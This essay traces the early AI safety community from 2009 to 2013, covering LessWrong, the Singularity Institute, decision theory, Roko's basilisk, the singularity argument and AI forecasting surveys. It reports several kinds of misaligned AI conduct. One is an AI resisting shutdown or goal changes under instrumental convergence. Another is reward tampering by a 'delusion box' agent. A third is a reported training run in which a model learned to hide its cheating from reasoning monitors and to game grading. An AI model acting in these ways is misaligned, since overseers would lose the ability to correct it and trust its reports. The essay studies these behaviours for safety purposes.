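# AI safety as a small online field, 2009–2013

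## 2009–2010: LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and a new decision theory

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In 2009 only a few dozen people worked on it or wrote about it, most of them at a small charity in California, at an institute in Oxford, or in the comment threads of a blog. They were less interested in the AI of their day than in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

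Their central worry went back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion". If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can build a better one still, and this process might eventually produce a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans. Many people called this event "the singularity". A superintelligence would probably achieve its goals, so it would matter greatly what those goals were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, used the name Friendly AI for a superintelligence whose goals are, by design, good for humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to set out the design features that would produce one. Building a superintelligence whose goals were bad for humans would be an existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for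 a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Yudkowsky had founded the charity, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Michael Vassar became its president in February 2009. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff listed only four full-time employees, including Vassar and Yudkowsky. The Oxford group was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks of every kind. At a conference there in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for nanotechnology weapons and higher than for engineered pandemics (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The participants had chosen to attend a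 conference on catastrophe, so they were not a representative sample.

### A forum on rationality

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky wrote about a post a day there, on probability, cognitive bias, evolution, quantum mechanics and why a machine's values would not match human ones by default. These essays became known as the Sequences. In early March 2009 he moved them to the new site as its first content and let other people post there too; Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* gives 5 March as the day posting opened. The software came from Reddit, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. LessWrong's "About" page credited the Future of Humanity Institute with bringing the site to its readers and defined its purpose, without mentioning AI, as "refining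 the art of human rationality".

The essays strongly affected some readers. Scott Alexander, an early contributor, already had an honours degree in philosophy when he read them. In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (Alexander, 2014), he remembered being "shocked and excited", though when he reread them they looked to him like a well-written Philosophy 101. In a comment under that essay, Yudkowsky estimated that about 15% of the material was original and about 60% was standard in at least one academic field. He thought a determined reader could have found the rest elsewhere.

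The Singularity Institute, an AI charity, wanted a forum on clear thinking mostly to find staff and supporters. In 2003 Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. Arguing for the cause directly had not worked. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), he wrote that after years of bogging down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", and he accepted that many of them would work on something else. The Institute openly described the forum as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being the Institute's initials) in its list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces.

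But Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and AGI for the first two months, until the end of April 2009, because he thought Overcoming Bias had lately dwelt on them too much. Users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named", as LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records, and about an Institute that must not be named. Recruiting continued anyway. That summer 15 forum readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, with the Institute's support, to work on projects to reduce existential risk. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more to come on a rolling basis.

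In February 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry, the adopted son of an Oxford professor, applies the scientific method to magic. The novel, which ran until March 2015, became a second recruiting tool, somewhat by accident. It reached people who would not have read an essay on Bayes' theorem, including several who later gave the charity substantial sums.

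### Who the readers were

Alexander surveyed the forum in late 2011 and published the answers as *2011 Survey Results*. He received 1,090 responses, more than six times as many as a first survey in 2009, though he could show that only 519 of the respondents had ever posted. Their mean age was 27, 89% were male, and 43% were students. A third worked in computing, but only 43 people (3.9%) worked in AI. The respondents included 18% who had found the forum through the novel and 11% who had found it through a friend.

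On AI itself the readers were less convinced than an outsider might have guessed. Asked which catastrophe they feared most, 17.8% named an engineered pandemic and 16.5% unfriendly AI, with nuclear war third. In the 2012 survey the share for AI fell to 13.5%, and environmental collapse overtook it. The median guess for the date of the singularity was 2080, and it had slipped from 2067 in 2009. (Most forecasters have since moved the other way. From December 2026, 2080 looks late.)

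These figures suggest that the Institute was not a very effective recruiter. About 38% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, so many people had read most of Yudkowsky's case and still worried more about something else. The question's wording accounts for part of this. In 2012 it covered only disasters before 2100, and a quarter of the 2011 respondents had put the singularity at 2150 or later. A reader who reanalysed 822 of the 2011 responses found that those with the closest ties to the forum, measured by reading, voting score and years of membership, were more likely to name unfriendly AI and expected the singularity sooner. A single survey cannot show whether the essays persuaded people slowly or whether the people they persuaded were more likely to stay.

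### Newcomb's problem

The forum's main technical product was a pair of decision theories, which are rules for working out which action is rational. The subject mattered to Yudkowsky because an AI that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its rule for choosing actions, so its designers would want a rule that the AI has no reason to replace. Few readers knew the subject, and even Alexander, who read nearly every comment on both blogs, recalled that he first learned decision theory existed around the time LessWrong began.

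The test case was a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99% of the time fills two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, or nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. After the boxes are filled, the player must choose whether to take only the opaque box or both.

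Evidential decision theorists rate an act by how good the news of it would be, so they work out the average payoff given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

They take one box. Causal decision theorists rate an act by what it causes, and the player can no longer change what is in the boxes. If the chance that the million is there is *q*, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. So causal theorists take both, and 99 times in 100 they get $1,000. One-boxers win more on average as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

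Evidential reasoning has trouble with other problems. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum. Gum helps prevent the abscesses, so everyone is better off chewing it. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses; among people without it, 8% and 11% do. But choosing to chew suggests that one has the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner abstains.

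Yudkowsky wanted a rule under which an agent would take one box and also chew the gum. Most two-boxers replied that this was incoherent, because in both cases the act is a sign of a fact it cannot influence. He thought the cases differed in what a causal reasoner would do if she could bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, because doing so causes the million to be there, but she would never bind herself to give up gum, because no resolution can alter her genes.

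### The choice as the output of a computation

Causal decision theorists represent a decision as a point in a diagram of causes and effects, and they evaluate an act by cutting its links to everything upstream. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that this cut is the mistake. In Newcomb's problem, the player's own source code is upstream of the act, and the predictor looked at that code before filling the box. A causal theorist who cuts that link calculates the same odds of finding the million whatever the player chooses.

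Timeless decision theory moves the cut. Two pocket calculators working out 7 × 8 will show the same answer, though neither affects the other, because both carry out one piece of arithmetic. In the same way the player's brain and the predictor's model of that brain carry out one computation. Yudkowsky added the output of that computation to the diagram as a point of its own, with one arrow running to the player's hand and another to the prediction. The player then reasons as follows:

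1. Suppose the computation outputs "one box". The hand takes one box, and with 99% probability the predictor's model gave the same output and the million is there. This is worth $990,000.
2. Suppose it outputs "two boxes". The prediction shifts too, and this is worth $11,000.
3. Output "one box".

In the gum case, no arrow leads from the computation to the gene, so supposing a different output doesn't change the gene, and chewing is the better choice. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) states the rule in one sentence that begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output" of the computation in question.

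The theory also appealed to people thinking about several AIs at once, because it allowed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two timeless reasoners who know that they run the same computation will cooperate even in a single round, because neither can suppose that its own output would differ from the other's. Yudkowsky also argued that a causal or evidential AI able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one across a large class of problems, which would mean abandoning the standard rule it was built on.

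In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had given causal theorists an answer to the complaint that their rule loses money. They argued that if a powerful predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich, but nothing follows about what is rational. On this view, Newcomb's predictor is no better than a being who pays a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replied that such a being pays for a particular belief, while Newcomb's predictor pays according to the choice alone, whatever reasoning the player used to reach it. He concluded that causal theorists couldn't excuse a rule that keeps losing by saying that the game is biased against its method.

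This did not settle the matter, because Yudkowsky judged a decision rule by how well its followers do, while causal theorists judge the act itself, at a moment when the box is already full or empty. They can agree that becoming a one-boxer last week would have earned them more money. In the forum's 2012 survey, 61% took one box and under 7% took two.

A more technical objection has proved harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later reworked the timeless theory as functional decision theory, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz pointed out that a reasoner who takes one box must ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output it does not give, which is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. The intended answer is clear for an exact copy of the reasoner, but Yudkowsky and Soares gave no general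 method for assigning probabilities under such a supposition. Schwarz wondered why they needed such a supposition, since a player could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which involves no false mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares had already identified the missing method in their paper as the theory's main open question. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein had also treated these "logical counterfactuals" as a promising direction for research, and no account of them has since won general acceptance.

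### Choosing a policy in advance

In August 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish and posted a theory of his own. It deals with a problem that timeless decision theory fails on, which Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, had described that March and called "counterfactual mugging". A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the player for $100. On heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The problem is whether she should pay once the coin has come up tails.

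A player who updates on what she sees, as timeless reasoners do, will refuse. Heads did not happen, and paying now costs $100 and buys nothing. Before the toss, though, the sums look different:

- Be someone who pays on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.
- Be someone who refuses: $0.

So a timeless reasoner who foresaw the game would want to change her own rule, which is the same defect Yudkowsky had found in causal reasoners. He acknowledged on the forum that an argument much like his own might commit him to Dai's theory, though he found some of its implications very hard to accept.

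Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI that knows its own source code, S, and has an input, X, made up of all its memories and sensations. The world is a larger program that runs S in one or more places, including inside the predictor's head. For each possible output, the AI works out how the whole program would go if S gave that output on X, and it picks the output with the best result on average. It never discards the possible worlds that its observations seem to exclude, which is why the theory was called "updateless". The heads world therefore keeps its weight of one half, and the AI pays.

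Dai used an example to show that this rule, which seems to rule out learning, leads an AI to learn when learning is useful. The AI must predict the colours of balls drawn one by one from an urn with five red and five white, and its score depends on the probabilities it states. Averaged over all possible orders, it scores best if the probability it gives for red before each draw is the share of red balls still in the urn. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities.

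Dai's first version still chose one output at a time, and in early 2010 he found a flaw in it. Imagine that somebody copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to pick A or B without talking. Each gets $10 if the picks differ. A copy who only asks "what should I output, given that I am number 1?" has no grounds for preferring either letter. The repair was to choose a complete plan first, for instance "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and then look up one's own line in it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

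EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the weight of that history if the algorithm implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how good the history is. It finds the best mapping before looking at any input, and from then on it simply obeys.

Dai acknowledged that he did not know how to build the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that the AI relies on to guess what follows from its outputs, or how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Academic philosophers were working on similar problems. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) discussed agents whom standard theory leads to disaster only because they cannot bind themselves in advance, and he rejected the usual defense that the theory is not at fault. Armstrong (2017), at Oxford, developed a theory of how to act when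 you are unsure which of several copies you are, and in *Anthropic Decision Theory* he described it as a version of Dai's.

### Roko's basilisk

The same ideas led to the forum's most notorious episode. On 23 July 2010 a user named Roko published a post about agents that bargain by predicting each other. He argued that if a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, wished it had been created sooner, it might adopt a policy of punishing people who knew it could exist and did too little to help create it. This implied that reading the post put people at risk, while those who had never heard the idea were safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not know about it.

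The argument is flawed because the superintelligence would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it exists, and it would have no reason to threaten a person whose settled policy is to ignore blackmail. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought the argument worked. But some readers were distressed, and he was appalled that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would post it in public. He angrily rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years.

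Deleting the post and banning discussion of it failed completely as moderation. The deletion, by the site's founder, looked like evidence that the danger was real, and the ban kept members who saw the flaw from explaining it where worried readers would find it. RationalWiki, a site hostile to the forum, kept a copy of the post. The name "Roko's basilisk", after the monster that kills whoever looks at it, spread through the press and was the first thing many people heard about LessWrong.

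### What AI researchers thought

Professional AI researchers outside LessWrong were also looking at some of the same questions. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were university and industry researchers, none of them from the Singularity Institute. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. One group studied the pace of progress and the possible loss of human control, another studied nearer-term disruptions, and a third studied ethics and law.

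In their report that August, Horvitz and Selman described the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. But its members agreed that research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems was valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. No such explosion had occurred by December 2026, so that part of their scepticism remains untested, while the research they asked for has become a large field. At the time, the panel led to little contact with Yudkowsky's circle. The clearest sign of contact came in December 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI in the third edition of the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

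## 2010–2013: The case for AI risk is written up for academics

The AAAI panel had asked for a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion". David Chalmers, a philosopher who works on consciousness, supplied one a year later. He turned his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, into *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a long article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He noted that people had mostly discussed the idea on internet forums, in popular books and at the Institute's own workshops, and he thought academics were wrong to ignore it. He set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents would have to say which premise they denied.

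### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was his term for a superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
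3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three hold, superintelligence will arrive unless a defeater prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which was cautious by the standards of the people Chalmers was reading. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater, though he was not confident that there would be one. When a government ban came up at West Point, the US Army's academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

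Chalmers's main argument for the first premise was that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that a working emulation would be AI. Some philosophers deny that any digital computer could do this. Chalmers replied that if the brain relies on exotic quantum processes, as Roger Penrose believes, the builders could use those processes too instead of an ordinary computer. John Searle and others hold that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it has an inner life. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should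 be able to do it faster.

David Chalmers was more cautious than the futurists about when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he gave it a probability of over one-half by 2100. He thought software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

The second premise requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. His best argument for the first premise relied on brain emulation, which has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He argued that emulated brains on fast hardware would help researchers find another method. He also expected machine learning to be extendible,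 since its users can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Developers have since taken that route, so the weakness of emulation matters less than it did in 2010.

### Do the gains keep up?

The third premise is Good's old argument. It assumes what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, then after fifty generations ability has multiplied by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … levels off at about 1.21, a total gain of about 21%.

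A slower decline in the gains can be nearly as bad for the argument. If the gains are 10%, then 10%/2, then 10%/3, and so on, ability has no upper limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to increase 100-fold.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggested that Alan Turing's design ability was not so far above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He also pointed out that the thesis only has to hold over a limited range, perhaps a hundred steps. It could also be about an ability other than "intelligence", such as programming, as long as that ability can be used to increase itself and other important abilities rise with it.

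In 2012 the journal published a large set of replies. Some critics, including the philosopher Jesse Prinz, doubted that general intelligence is a single thing that can be measured in both people and machines. Robin Hanson accepted much of the argument but saw the coming conflict between humans and machines as a version of the old conflict between generations. In another journal that year, Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, wrote that treating early successes in AI as steps towards a thinking machine is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. He took the comparison from his brother Stuart.

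*Singularity Hypotheses*, a book published the same year and edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues, included both believers and sceptics. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon contributed "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that the outcome could be ruinous if nobody controlled the process. Their most useful addition was a list of advantages that a machine has over a brain of equal ability, such as being able to copy itself onto any free hardware and edit its own workings. Copying strengthens Chalmers' case, because a million human-level researchers might make fast progress even if none of them is a genius. Elsewhere in the book, the physicist Theodore Modis warned that rapid growth tends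 to flatten into an S-shaped curve.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, Yudkowsky recast the matter as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its intelligence to get better algorithms or faster hardware, which give it more intelligence to invest. The outcome depends on how much each round yields compared with the last. He looked for evidence in chess programs, the history of computer chips and above all human evolution. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced them in a few million years with no sign that further improvements were becoming much harder to find. He thought this was evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but he did not claim to have measured the curve of returns. He proposed that each side write down the curve it assumed and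 say which observations would refute it.

Few people challenged the growth assumption for some years, and the most careful attack came much later, in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence but denies that they will then quickly go far beyond it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and only vast increases in spending kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. And exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear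 gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. Thorstad also replies to the example of Turing. He argues that one case from the early days of computing shows nothing about returns after many rounds of improvement, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

These are good objections to the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold within months, but they are weaker against more modest claims. *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and defends the weak one as better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but defends the possibility of a short burst of self-improvement large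 enough to matter. An AI could be very hard to control without being as far above us as we are above mice.

Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration either, because AI systems that do research would add to the supply of it. Suppose that AI does all the work, and that each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the AI's ability *r* times. The next doubling of the total then needs twice as much work, but the AI is 2ʳ times as able, so it takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In Thorstad's own example, research effort on chips rose about 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* about 5. But people helped design those chips, and *r* could be much lower for AI research, especially if experiments have to wait for scarce hardware.

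As of late 2026, evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that AI is taking over some components of the work while humans remain involved.

### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

An intelligence explosion would be good news if very intelligent machines were also benevolent. Bostrom, at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the standard reasons for not counting on this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could devote itself to human welfare or to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis has small exceptions. A very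 simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom addressed the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and do it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if moral facts exist, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and a machine could likewise be very capable whether or not it deserved to be called rational.

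This defence works partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. It shows that a brilliant planner with terrible goals is possible, but leaves open whether the methods people actually use to build brilliant planners also tend to give them some moral understanding.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described similar "basic drives" in 2008. Take an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible:

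- It will calculate more digits if it is still running next year. It therefore has a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival.
- If the operators change its goal to growing roses, it will calculate fewer digits. Judged by the goal it has now, the change is bad, so it has a reason to resist.

The second reason may be more fundamental than the first, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another keeps pursuing the same goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that visibly changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

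The same reasoning applies to better technology, greater intelligence and more resources. A modest goal may not stop an AI from seeking these things. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips could make them and then use resources forever to check that it has 32, provided that checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. Such an AI could have a reason to get rid of humans, because they use resources and might interfere.

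Neither thesis shows that AI systems will have dangerous goals. The first concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom noted that a possible combination of intelligence and goals is not necessarily easy to build, although he guessed that a machine with the goal of calculating pi would be easier to make than one with human values. Developers have since trained their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and his comparison has little bearing on that approach. The second thesis concerns what an agent has reason to do, and it applies only if the agent has a goal that reaches into the future and enough power for the reason to matter. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), in which the AI developer assessed the dangers of its own models, includes "Lack of Consistent Dangerous Goals" among its main claims. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell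 drew the same distinction between possible and likely machines in their objections to the Institute.

### Agents that control their own reward

A 2011 paper made one part of the worry more exact. Developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour and letting it learn to get more. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could tamper with its own inputs. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect learner, which no real computer could run, and gave it a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations and reward before receiving them.

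The reward-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself made-up observations. The greatest possible reward is then always available, whatever is happening in the outside world, and the only remaining threat is a change to the agent's own code that would end the arrangement. Ring and Orseau showed that, under reasonable assumptions, this agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive. Agents that seek to reach a set goal or to predict their inputs correctly also use the box. Of the four types studied, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for it, because made-up observations would teach it nothing.

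Real models are far from ideal agents, and they learn habits from training instead of reasoning everything out from a reward. But they do find ways to collect reward without doing what their developers intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention cheating less, but it didn't cheat less. According to a passage of Google's full report reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not expose the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of cheating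 stayed roughly constant. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product, but it shows how a badly placed reward can teach a model to hide the behaviour that its developers want to remove.

Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google released, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google had designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A pure reward-seeker of the kind Ring and Orseau studied would have disabled the monitoring whenever doing so increased its reward. This result is therefore some evidence that current training does not produce such agents, at least in situations the testers thought to try.

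### Guessing the date

The urgency of AI risk depended on when human-level AI might arrive, which people had been guessing since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong at Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied these guesses using 257 statements about the future of AI that the Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, no matter when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that futurists predict AI just in time to save their own lives. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed.

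The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error. The clustering at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column and is still a good reason to distrust confident dates.

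Between late 2012 and the spring of 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming science continued without serious disruption. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 answered.

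| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All (medians) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The typical respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of such a machine. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that its arrival would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, a category that included existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave 8%.

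The poll has obvious weaknesses. People who go to AGI conferences tend to believe in AGI, and they supplied 42% of the answers. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, and others with no interest in the question may well have ignored it. Still, the four groups' estimates all fell around the middle of the century, several decades earlier than the LessWrong readers' median of 2080.

In December 2026 the poll's dates look cautious. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that AI experts, professional-grade forecasters and the public had all expected slower progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of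 the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Even so, AI does not yet do most human professions, and Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output. Progress has also been slower than the boldest forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Chalmers said that he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and far fewer people would be surprised now. For half a century, people had wrongly predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The same prediction made in 2012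 would put AI between 2027 and 2037, which may turn out to be about right.

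## 2010–2012: Outside critics, the tool AI debate and effective altruism

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Goertzel served as the Institute's director of research, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He gave up the title in 2010, after the Institute had lost interest in the project.

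In October 2010, Goertzel described his work on his blog, and many supporters of the Singularity Institute commented. Several said they hoped he would fail because they feared his work would kill everyone. One compared switching on an AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

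The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could do this. He denied that anyone had shown it to be likely, and since he could find no clear argument for the idea in print, he pieced one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
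2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning an intelligence explosion too fast for people to stop.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

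Goertzel found the first premise plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring empathy. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He expected a hard takeoff only after a machine had obviously matched a very intelligent human, and fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong opinion on the fourth premise and thought experiments with early AGI would have to settle it.

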